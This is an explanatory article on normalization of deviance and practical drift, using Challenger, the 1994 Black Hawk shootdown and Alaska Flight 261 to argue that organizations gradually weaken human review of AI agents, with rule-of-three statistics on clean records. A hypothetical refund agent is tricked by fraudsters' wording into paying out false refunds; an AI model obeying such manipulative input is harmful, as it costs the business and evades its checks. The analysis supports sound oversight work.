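# Normalization of deviance and practical drift in long-running AI deployments

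## What is normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to see a risk or practice as normal even though it once fell outside the group's own standards. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, despite years of trouble with its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Safety writers have since applied the idea to medicine, aviation and software. Jens Rasmussen, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker have described related ways in which ordinary work can gradually lead to an accident. Normalization of deviance may also occur in organizations that keep an AI system running for months or years without a disaster.

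Vaughan wanted to know how each launch had looked at the time to the people who approved it. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she drew on 160 interviews from the official inquiry, her own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. In *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education interview, she calls the result an ethnography because she was trying to reconstruct a culture as well as a chain of decisions.

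Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary for people who fight wildfires, explains that engineers first read a piece of information as a sign of danger and then, after official consideration, reinterpreted it as acceptable. The "deviance" was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. The name is easily misread as meaning that people were breaking rules.

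### How a scorched seal became an accepted risk

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against the hot gas inside. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring meant to hold if the primary failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody at either organization expected hot gas to touch the rings.

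Engineers at Marshall had doubts about the joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 pressure test, it opened slightly where Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and he drafted two further warnings that his branch chief signed and sent to senior managers. The Commission found no reply to either. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inch. NASA's top-level review for the next flight did not discuss the erosion.

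Vaughan treats that first acceptance as the critical one. The engineers had expected no damage, they found damage, and they judged it tolerable, which gave every later review a precedent to build on. In her book she describes a sequence that then repeated itself:

1. A sign of danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials accept the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

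An example from early 1984 shows how careful this cycle could look to the people involved. A February flight returned with eroded primary rings in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a tracking record. Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and in laboratory tests a ring missing 0.095 inch still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. On March 30 the top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". That flight launched a week later and returned with another eroded ring. The Commission put the margin behind this decision at roughly five percent, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal.

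The boundary of what was considered acceptable kept moving. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and for the first time hot gas got past a primary ring in a field joint, which connects a booster's main segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said the grease behind the ring had turned black as coal. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". In June engineers opened a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. Its primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held.

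Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold that someone must resolve or justify before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row. He blamed the damage on a leak test whose pressure was too low and could have hidden a bad ring, and Marshall had since raised the pressure. Mulloy had placed no constraint on the field joints, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too.

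Competent engineers went along with this, Vaughan argues, because of the pattern in which the information reached them. Damage on one flight would be followed by several flights without damage, so each fix seemed to have worked. She calls these mixed signals. The cold before the January 1985 launch was a weak signal because the engineers suspected that it mattered but had little data, and three freezing nights in a row in Florida seemed unlikely to happen again. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight and had become a routine signal. Because it matched predictions, it seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint.

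The leak test illustrates this last point. Technicians blew air into the joint to check that the rings were seated, but at higher pressure the air also blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rubber. By the Commission's count, 12 percent of flights had ring trouble in the nozzle joints at the lowest test pressure, 56 percent at the next and 88 percent at the highest. Thiokol and NASA both knew of the link, but they judged it more important to be sure that the rings were seated. They relied on the second ring to seal the joint if the first failed, even though NASA had officially stopped counting it as a dependable backup in December 1982.

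Taken individually, the five steps also fairly describe how engineers learn. No test program could have predicted everything the shuttle would meet in flight, and a team that never revised its expectations would never have flown. Reviewers went wrong when they began comparing new damage with the damage on earlier flights instead of with the original design, under which any erosion was a fault. NASA's paperwork then entrenched the new standard. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that the booster office no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it as one. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the file on the problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, an engineer, told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

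### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented his engineers' recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the coldest they had been at any previous launch.

The Marshall managers did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was writing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. The engineers' charts did not help their case, because although the 53°F flight had the worst leak of gas past the rings, a flight at 75°F had leaked too,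 and some test data suggested that a ring would work at 30°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers reversed the recommendation, and Thiokol rejoined the call to support the launch.

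Both sides in that room later described the same reversal to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Boisjoly recalled a colleague's remark that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, when a readiness review normally required them to prove that it was safe. Lund said that the roles had switched without his noticing, and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." A long series of accepted risks does harm by shifting the burden of proof in this way. Once flying with eroded rings counted as normal, a launch needed no new justification, and anyone who wanted to stop it had to prove that it was unsafe.

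The managers looked only at flights on which rings had been damaged and saw no pattern with temperature among them. The Commission later added the flights without damage. For the field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, heat damage occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Nobody had charted these data before the launch, although they were available. A chart would not have proved that the motor would fail at 30°F, but it would have been the sort of quantitative argument that Marshall was demanding.

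Vaughan attributes the demand for hard numbers more to habit than to bad faith. NASA's engineering culture required them before a launch as a safety rule. That night everyone applied the rule to a proposal *not* to launch, when an experienced engineer's hunch should have been enough. The distance between sites made things worse. While Thiokol was off the line, the top Marshall decision maker was listing the people he would need to call to cancel the launch, but the engineers in Utah didn't know this. When Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke, so the other two sites never learned that the engineers still objected.

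### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Two conditions kept the cycle going for years. One was production pressure, the influence of schedules, costs and competition on safety decisions. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress a kind of space bus that would largely pay for itself, so the program's survival depended on its launch rate. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", which implied that testing was over. From then on, Vaughan writes, engineers whose data showed that the boosters were safe to fly could not halt the schedule to find out why the joints behaved as they did.

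On the last evening, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline without being ordered to. They wanted a decision before crews began fueling, because canceling later would mean draining the tank at great expense. They made their charts so hurriedly that they never reviewed them together. The pressure was also selective. In *System Effects*, a chapter written after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, Vaughan notes that the agency always stopped flying for a clear threat such as a cracked fuel duct. It did not stop for ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating.

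Her other condition is structural secrecy, in which the division of labor and the hierarchy keep safety information from people who could act on it, even though no one is hiding it. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Officials at the top depended on the booster engineers for both data and interpretation, so reviewers at each level tended to approve the conclusions of the level below. Information was also lost on the way up. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that identified temperature as a concern was reduced to a single chart for the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. The safety staff could not correct for these problems because they depended on the programs they oversaw for funding and could not run independent tests.

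Testimony suggests that Vaughan slightly overstates how much senior officials knew. She says that everyone at the agency knew of the erosion and that they differed only over how serious it was. But John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign had he known in 1982 that the backup ring was unreliable. The Commission also asked four senior officials, including the launch director, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections to the launch, and none had. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had decided that the matter did not need to go higher.

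### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that the Commission's report had at first led her to look for "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Sociologists call this kind of explanation the amoral calculator view. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes it as a version of rational choice theory in which decision makers weigh costs against benefits, but self-interest, money or politics distorts their judgment so much that they deliberately do wrong.

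Several facts count against that reading of Challenger. A second launch window was open that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, so managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited a few hours for warmer weather. They had canceled launches before. The engineers who protested the night before the launch had repeatedly recommended flying in earlier years, despite the trouble with the joints. NASA also allowed no outside communication with a crew in the first 48 hours of a flight, which undermines the popular rumor that it needed the crew in orbit for a live link with President Reagan's State of the Union address.

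Vaughan found that managers had kept to every NASA rule for launch decisions, from the first work on the boosters to the final night, and she says she saw conformity at work. Following all the rules was part of what reassured them. That they followed the rules is the point most often lost in retelling, and even sympathetic summaries blur it. Columbia Magazine describes the concept as deviation from "safety protocols", a few paragraphs after reporting that NASA consistently followed its decision procedure. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, writes of "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which presents a feature of the organization's structure as a habit of concealment.

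The phrase "every rule" goes somewhat too far. The Commission found that NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the program's second-highest level, and that this constraint was never reported there. Mulloy maintained that the cold-weather dispute violated no launch criterion and belonged at his own level. Vaughan's claim is about the rules for deciding on a launch, which are narrower than the rules for reporting problems, and it mostly holds for them. Most of the decisions she studied followed the rules.

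The Commission was harsher. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to "a kind of Russian roulette". *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission as finding that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account is compatible only with the claim that they should have known.

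Her account makes blame harder to assign, and a reader may fairly resist that, because people had choices. Reinartz could have called his superiors, and Mulloy could have left his own constraint in place. Robert Ebeling of Thiokol had told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he admitted that he had not told "the right people". Normalization explains why most of those involved saw no need to stop, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have stopped.

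The disagreement matters because it changes the remedy. Most legal control of organizations rests on deterrence, as Vaughan pointed out in a 1998 article. Punishment deters people who weigh the consequences of breaking rules, but it does little about people who sincerely believe that they are safe. If her explanation is right, replacing an organization's managers can leave in place the process that misled them.

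### AI systems and the people who check them

In AI deployments, a check is a step meant to catch an AI system's error before it does harm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or changing files. Many agents have a check called a permission prompt, a request for a person's approval before they act. Another check is a human reviewer, who reads what an AI system has produced or proposed and can correct or reject it before it takes effect. A third is a safety operator, who rides in a driverless car during testing, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake.

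A long-running AI system regularly behaves in small, unexpected ways, and each time this causes no harm, the people in charge have a reason to treat the next oddity as normal. The checks meant to prevent an accident take time and money every day, while the accident may never have happened, so the case for loosening them grows stronger with each month that passes without one.

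## How does everyday practice drift toward danger when nobody decides that it should?

Before the Challenger disaster, engineers saw the damage to the O-rings, discussed it and formally accepted it. Work can also become more dangerous without any such decision, as people make small adjustments that save time or money and that nobody regards as a safety matter.

In a hypothetical online shop, an AI agent handles refunds. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and proposes a payment. At launch, clerks read and approve every refund and rarely find anything to correct. They read half of the refunds after five months, one in five after nine, one in twenty after fourteen, and one in fifty after eighteen. A manager approves each reduction after a few uneventful months, and nobody ever proposes to stop checking.

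### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen (1997) modeled this drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Rasmussen, a Danish researcher, began by designing safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led him to shift his attention from the machinery to its operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually to managers and lawmakers.

Jens Rasmussen observes that written instructions never fully determine how people work. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the person carrying it out has several under way at once and must still choose when and how to do it. As a result, he writes, people practically never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike by following them exactly.

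The model treats this freedom as a space in which work can move around. Three boundaries enclose it:

- Economic failure, beyond which the organization cannot pay its way.
- Unacceptable workload, beyond which people will not or cannot keep up.
- The safety boundary, beyond which people can no longer do the work without an accident.

Inside the space, work varies a little from day to day as people respond to local conditions. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variation lets people discover easier ways to do a job, and they tend to keep the ones that save effort. Managers meanwhile push for ways that save money. Rasmussen calls these two pressures gradients. One pushes work away from exhaustion and the other pushes it away from bankruptcy, and together they move it toward the safety boundary. A manager sees the budget every month and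 a worker knows when a shift has been too hard, but people usually get no such regular warning that they are near the safety boundary. If they cross it and the step is irreversible, an accident may follow.

Safety campaigns can counter this drift by persuading people to stop at a perceived boundary short of the real one, which leaves a margin for error. Rasmussen expects this to work only while the campaign continues, because the pressures it opposes are constant. He also doubts that engineers can solve the problem by building in a wider margin, since people tend to use it up. He cites anti-lock brakes as an example. He prefers to locate the boundary and make it visible to the people working near it.

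At the refund shop, the clerks' wages create the pressure to cut costs, and the tedium of reading hundreds of correct refunds creates the pressure to save effort. The safety boundary is the review rate below which a serious fault could drain the refund account before a clerk found it, and nobody at the shop knows that rate.

The model predicts the direction in which an organization will move, but it has no units, so it can't be used to measure how fast the organization is moving or how far it has left to go. Rasmussen's main evidence is court reports on four disasters: the chemical plant accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl reactor accident, and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He reads them as cases of gradual migration under cost pressure, where others had seen a coincidence of independent failures. Four disasters can show that the process exists, but not how many organizations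 face the same pressures and never have an accident.

### How layers of defense hide the edge

Designers of hazardous systems usually provide several independent defenses, so that one failure does no harm. Rasmussen argues that this redundancy also hides lapses in any one defense. If someone skips a precaution and the other defenses hold, nothing happens, and nobody has a reason to restore the precaution. Whether one person can safely skip a precaution then depends on which ones other people have dropped, often in departments that person never deals with. Where pressure to cut costs dominates, he expects the defenses to degenerate systematically over time.

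Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. The company had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and operations managers were pressing the crew for time. People in different parts of the business made these choices at different times, each trying to run their own part efficiently, and none of them could see the combined effect. One ordinary action was then enough to sink the ship. Rasmussen thinks that if an extra safeguard had prevented that action, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

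The refund shop also has layers of defense: the clerks, a fraud team whose software holds back suspicious payments, and an accounts department that reconciles the totals once a month. Suppose the fraud team loosens its filter to reduce false alarms, reasoning that clerks read every refund anyway. No losses follow, because the clerks are still reading every refund. A few months later the clerks begin to read fewer refunds, reasoning that the fraud filter will stop anything serious. Again no losses follow, because nobody has yet tried to cheat the agent. Each team now has evidence that its change was harmless, even though each relies on a defense the other has weakened.

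Cutting the review rate also makes the agent look better. If it issues 1,000 refunds a day and gets two wrong, clerks who read every refund can catch both, while clerks who read one in fifty will find an error about once every 25 days. The number of known errors falls by 98 percent, although the agent still makes as many. A manager who looks only at known errors then has a reason to cut reviews further.

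### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, had been a victim of friendly fire. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he studied how American fighter pilots came to shoot down two American helicopters, and he named the underlying process practical drift. His publisher, Princeton University Press, gives his definition in its summary of the book as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

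On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. They were in a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up to protect Kurdish refugees. The GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, lists the passengers as American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was in the air to prevent this kind of mistake.

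Snook's theory describes four stages, which depend on how closely groups rely on one another at the time and whether people follow the rules or do what the task at hand requires. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014), a thesis that develops the theory, explains each stage. The facts of the shootdown come mainly from a later reanalysis, *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey).

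In the design stage, rule writers plan for the worst case, partly because nobody wants the blame for an accident caused by lax rules. The rules for the no-fly zone were written this way. Fighters had to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Aircraft crossing into it had to change their radio frequency and electronic identification code. On the AWACS, the controller for the approach route was supposed to hand each aircraft over to the controller for the zone. A fighter pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a senior officer on the AWACS and wait for approval before firing.

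Next, people apply the rules to ordinary days, when the worst case rarely happens. Much of the effort looks wasted, and Bisbey calls this stage unstable because people have to choose between the procedure and the job. The Black Hawks usually flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, and spent little time there. The controllers probably thought it was inefficient to hand the helicopters over on the way in and again on the way out.

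The next stage is local adaptation. The controllers left the helicopters with the approach controller for the whole trip. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they were officially exempt from waiting for the fighter sweep. They stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone, and somebody had told the operation's commander that this was a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Their pilots did not know that the zone had its own identification code. This stage is stable because the new practice suits the work and each day without trouble reinforces it.

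It ends when the groups suddenly need one another. That morning the helicopters flew on from Zakhu toward Irbil, deep inside the zone, and mountains hid them from radar. The F-15 pilots had been told repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be there. The F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopter flight plans, but the F-15 squadron had not, and nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exemption. When the lead pilot queried the helicopters' identification code, he got no valid response. He reported the contact to the AWACS, and a controller told him that the AWACS showed nothing at that location. When he called again, the controller saw something but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past at speed, mistook the Black Hawks for Russian-made helicopters of a type Iraq used, and fired.

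The pilots relied on the controllers to know who was in the zone, and the controllers relied on the helicopters to stay near its edge. *The social process of escalation*, an article on crisis management in health care, describes Snook's explanation that behavior which made sense locally under normal conditions failed once the groups became tightly dependent on each other.

The commanders had foreseen that practice in the zone would move away from what crews learned at home. They put experienced staff on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. The shootdown happened on this crew's first flight. One expert was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area, read a book and taken a nap.

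Leveson and colleagues dispute some of Snook's account. He attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. They reply that the approach controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side, which strengthens the case for drift. But they also found that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so the controllers had adapted the one for airplanes. That weakens the case, because on this point there was no specific procedure to drift from. Other failures were specific to that morning or came from the pilots' training. The lead pilot did not report to the senior officer before firing, and he made no second pass to confirm what he had seen.

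Snook's four stages form a loop. After an accident, an organization tends to write more rules, again for the worst case. Bisbey, citing Sidney Dekker's 2011 book on drift for the point about overcorrection, explains that these rules widen the gap between the procedure and everyday work, so the process starts again. If the refund shop lost money and then made clerks read every refund and complete a ten-item form for each, it would recreate the tedium that had led it to cut the reviews, and it would give clerks more steps to skip.

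### Drift into failure

Dekker, a safety researcher who has written mainly about aviation, coined the phrase "drift into failure". In *Why we need new accident models*, he acknowledges that the idea of migration toward a boundary comes from Rasmussen. Dekker adds an account of how this migration proceeds through the official decisions of the bodies that are supposed to prevent accidents.

His main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The screw and its nut needed regular grease to keep the thread from wearing away. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended lubricating the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for Alaska meant about 2,550 hours.

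Several of these increases happened without any change to the instructions for the screw itself. For example, mechanics greased it at every second inspection of a certain type, so when the interval between those inspections grew from 350 to 500 hours, the interval between lubrications grew from 700 to 1,000.

A separate check measured thread wear, and the interval between these checks rose from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. At the accident airplane's last check, in 1997, the measured wear was exactly at the permitted limit. Six days and several shift changes later, a second measurement showed less wear, and the airline returned the plane to service. Nobody had to keep the readings from one check to the next, so there was no record of the wear increasing.

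Dekker blames an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure what it saves by keeping a plane in service, but it cannot measure how much safety it has given up. If the plane lands, the decision seems safe. Reporting systems don't correct this, because people report departures from normal practice, and what counts as normal changes. By 1996, the official schedule included a maintenance interval that would have counted as a lapse before 1985.

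He writes of the longer check intervals, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." The regulator had agreed to them. That is a fair description of the schedule, but his account also includes practices that departed from a standard. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from its last scheduled lubrication. The airline's only tool for the wear check was homemade and fell far short of the manufacturer's specifications. The drift on Flight 261 therefore included both approved changes and the ordinary kind of drift that Snook describes.

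Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists five features that together may characterize the process:

1. Scarcity and competition: finance firms that did not adopt a popular formula for rating bundles of mortgages risked losing business to those that did.
2. Small steps: the lubrication interval on the MD-80 grew about eightfold, one modest extension at a time.
3. Sensitive dependence on initial conditions, meaning that a minor change can have large effects later: NASA reclassified debris from the shuttle's foam as a maintenance issue, and foam later led to the loss of Columbia.
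4. Unruly technology, which behaves unpredictably in use even when experts understand its parts: the mortgage formula, called the Gaussian copula, worked well in isolation but helped to set off a financial crisis once the whole market relied on it.
5. Contribution of the protective structure: the aviation regulator concurred with the longer gaps between wear checks.

All five could occur at the refund shop. Competitors might promise instant refunds. The review rate already falls in small steps. In the second month, someone might relabel duplicate payments as "goodwill adjustments", which would permanently remove them from the error count. A new version of the underlying model might respond differently to the same complaint. An auditor might confirm that clerks read one refund in fifty, as the policy requires.

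The list is less useful for telling a dangerous organization from a safe one, because almost every business has competitors and changes its practices gradually. Dekker himself remarks that drift is easy to see in retrospect, and critics cite this as a weakness of the whole idea. The protective structure adds the most to the earlier theories, because it gives a reason to distrust an approval that might otherwise be treated as final.

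### Does anyone have to break a rule?

Suppose in the shop's nineteenth month a group of fraudsters finds wording that gets the agent to refund goods nobody has returned. Thousands of payments go out over a holiday weekend. The fraud team assumes the clerks would have caught the problem, the clerks assume the filter would have, and the accounts department finds the loss at the end of the month. Each theory explains this failure differently.

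| Theory | Explanation of the loss | Must someone have broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Managers had discussed some odd refunds early on and judged them acceptable, and those judgments became precedents. | No. They may have followed the approval process exactly. |
| Boundary model | Wages and tedium kept pushing the review rate down, and no equal pressure pushed it up. | No, although in practice people always depart from some instructions. |
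| Practical drift | The fraud team's procedure still assumed that clerks read every refund. | Usually. Practice must at least have separated from a written procedure. |
| Drift into failure | Managers and auditors approved each reduction, which made it the starting point for the next. | No. The rule can change along with the practice. |

Theories of drift differ on whether people follow rules, mostly because they concern different kinds of rules. Vaughan found that NASA's managers followed the procedure for deciding on a launch, whereas Rasmussen says that hardly anyone follows instructions to the letter. Both can be right. Even a busy organization can comply fully with a decision procedure, which tells people whom to consult and what to sign. Instructions for a task are harder to follow exactly because they have to fit conditions that their author could not foresee.

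If the shop's manual still requires a clerk to approve every refund, the clerks are breaking the rule, and anyone who compares their work with the manual will discover the drift. But if the manager revised the manual at each step, clerks who check one refund in fifty are following it fully. Their work then no longer shows practical drift, though the drift persists in the fraud team's outdated assumption about that work. Dekker would still call the whole sequence drift. He quotes the sociologist Brian Wynne's observation that in technical work "rules follow evolving practices", and on that view a compliance audit is a poor way to look for the problem.

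It also matters whether anybody saw a warning. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a 2026 paper on the governance of AI agents, describes Vaughan's process and Snook's as different ways of reaching the same result. In Vaughan's, people recognize a danger sign and gradually come to expect it, while in Snook's they drop a step because it is inconvenient, and there may never have been a danger sign. An investigator who suspects the first would read the minutes of meetings where managers discussed the odd refunds. An investigator who suspects the second would need to watch the clerks and the fraud team at work and ask each what they believe the other does, because the minutes would be little help.

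The theories also predict different outcomes. Snook's third stage is stable, so the shop could keep reading one refund in fifty for years and run into serious trouble only when an outside event made its departments depend on one another. In Rasmussen's model the pressures never stop, so the review rate should fall from one in fifty to one in a hundred. Review rates from many firms could show which pattern is more common. Bisbey notes that nearly everything known about practical drift comes from investigations after accidents, which are poorly suited to settling the question.

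Rasmussen and Dekker disagree most deeply about control. Rasmussen regards risk management as a control problem, like keeping a chemical process within its limits, and believes that careful study of a particular system can reveal its boundaries. Dekker argues that nobody can fully describe a complex organization, and that trying to regulate one this way wrongly treats it as a machine. He recommends bringing in outsiders to question what insiders regard as normal, and treating each small change as an experiment that people can reverse. Rasmussen's approach seems more practical for a refund agent, at least at first, because the shop can count the agent's payments, limit them and estimate how much money it would lose before a clerk noticed a fault. Dekker's doubts matter more when an agent has many kinds of task and its mistakes can spread into systems that its owners don't watch.

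The shop can't use any of these theories to determine whether one refund in fifty is too few to check. The reduction might be sensible, since reading every refund costs money and tired clerks miss things. Rasmussen allows that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. But the shop never tried to locate the boundary. At each step, it took the quiet months before as evidence that fewer checks would be enough.

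## How much safety does a long clean record prove?

The refund shop cut its reviews because nothing had gone wrong. A run without failures is evidence of safety, so the managers' instinct was reasonable, but they never worked out how much evidence they had. Simple algebra shows how much safety a clean record can prove at best.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and a failure on one task makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The agent gets through one task safely with probability 1 − p, and through n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would have taken a good deal of luck, which by convention means a 5 percent chance:

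(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. With any higher rate, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe just because no patient has yet come to harm.

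After 10,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, so it reaches 10,000 in ten days. An agent that failed at the bound would make about 110 bad payments a year, and ten clean days can't rule this out. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has a 37 percent chance of producing the same clean record, so the record doesn't prove that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The true rate may also be far below the bound, or zero. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean tasks.

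### Driverless cars as a test case

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the human death rate) without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

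Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in the 2016 calculation. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate figure for them.

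For less severe harm, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so the same mileage can be enough to compare injury rates but too little to compare death rates. Organizations likewise take longer to learn about the rare failures they fear most than about frequent ones.

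Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a safety mailing list in December 2025, objecting that it assumed only a hundred cars. By his arithmetic, 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether anyone could establish safety *before* allowing cars onto the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars would already be there. Strigini conceded that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its environment changes, which is normally wrong. He still finds it useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

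### A record earned with a check in place

Waymo's software can contact a remote worker for guidance in uncommon situations, and the company credits this arrangement with helping it expand safely. Its mileage is therefore stronger evidence about cars with remote help available than about the same cars without it.

An AI with a clean record under human review can be much less safe without it. Suppose an AI makes a harmful error once in 1,000 tasks and human reviewers catch 90 percent of its errors, so that one task in 10,000 ends in harm. Over 5,000 tasks, the organization should expect 0.5 harms, and the most likely outcome is a clean record, with a probability of 0.9999^5000, or about 61 percent. If a manager takes that record as a sign that the reviewers are unnecessary and removes them, the same AI should cause 5 harms over the next 5,000 tasks, and the chance of none falls to 0.999^5000,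 which is under 1 percent.

Very different systems can produce the same record:

| The AI errs once in | Reviewers catch | Chance of 5,000 tasks without harm | Harms expected in the next 5,000 tasks without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks | 0% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 tasks | 90% | 61% | 5 |
| 100 tasks | 99% | 61% | 50 |

The rule of three doesn't help to tell them apart. For 5,000 clean tasks, it gives a bound of 6 in 10,000 on the rate of harm *with review*. To get a bound for the AI alone, the manager must divide by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If they miss a tenth, the bound becomes 6 in 1,000, or 30 harms per 5,000 tasks. Nobody can work out that share from a record that contains no harm.

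Only the number of reviewers' corrections could distinguish a good AI from a bad AI with good reviewers. An organization that logs only harm doesn't record that number. Over 5,000 tasks, reviewers should correct 4 or 5 errors in the table's second row and about 50 in the third. Each correction is a near miss, although people in experiments often treat near misses as successes.

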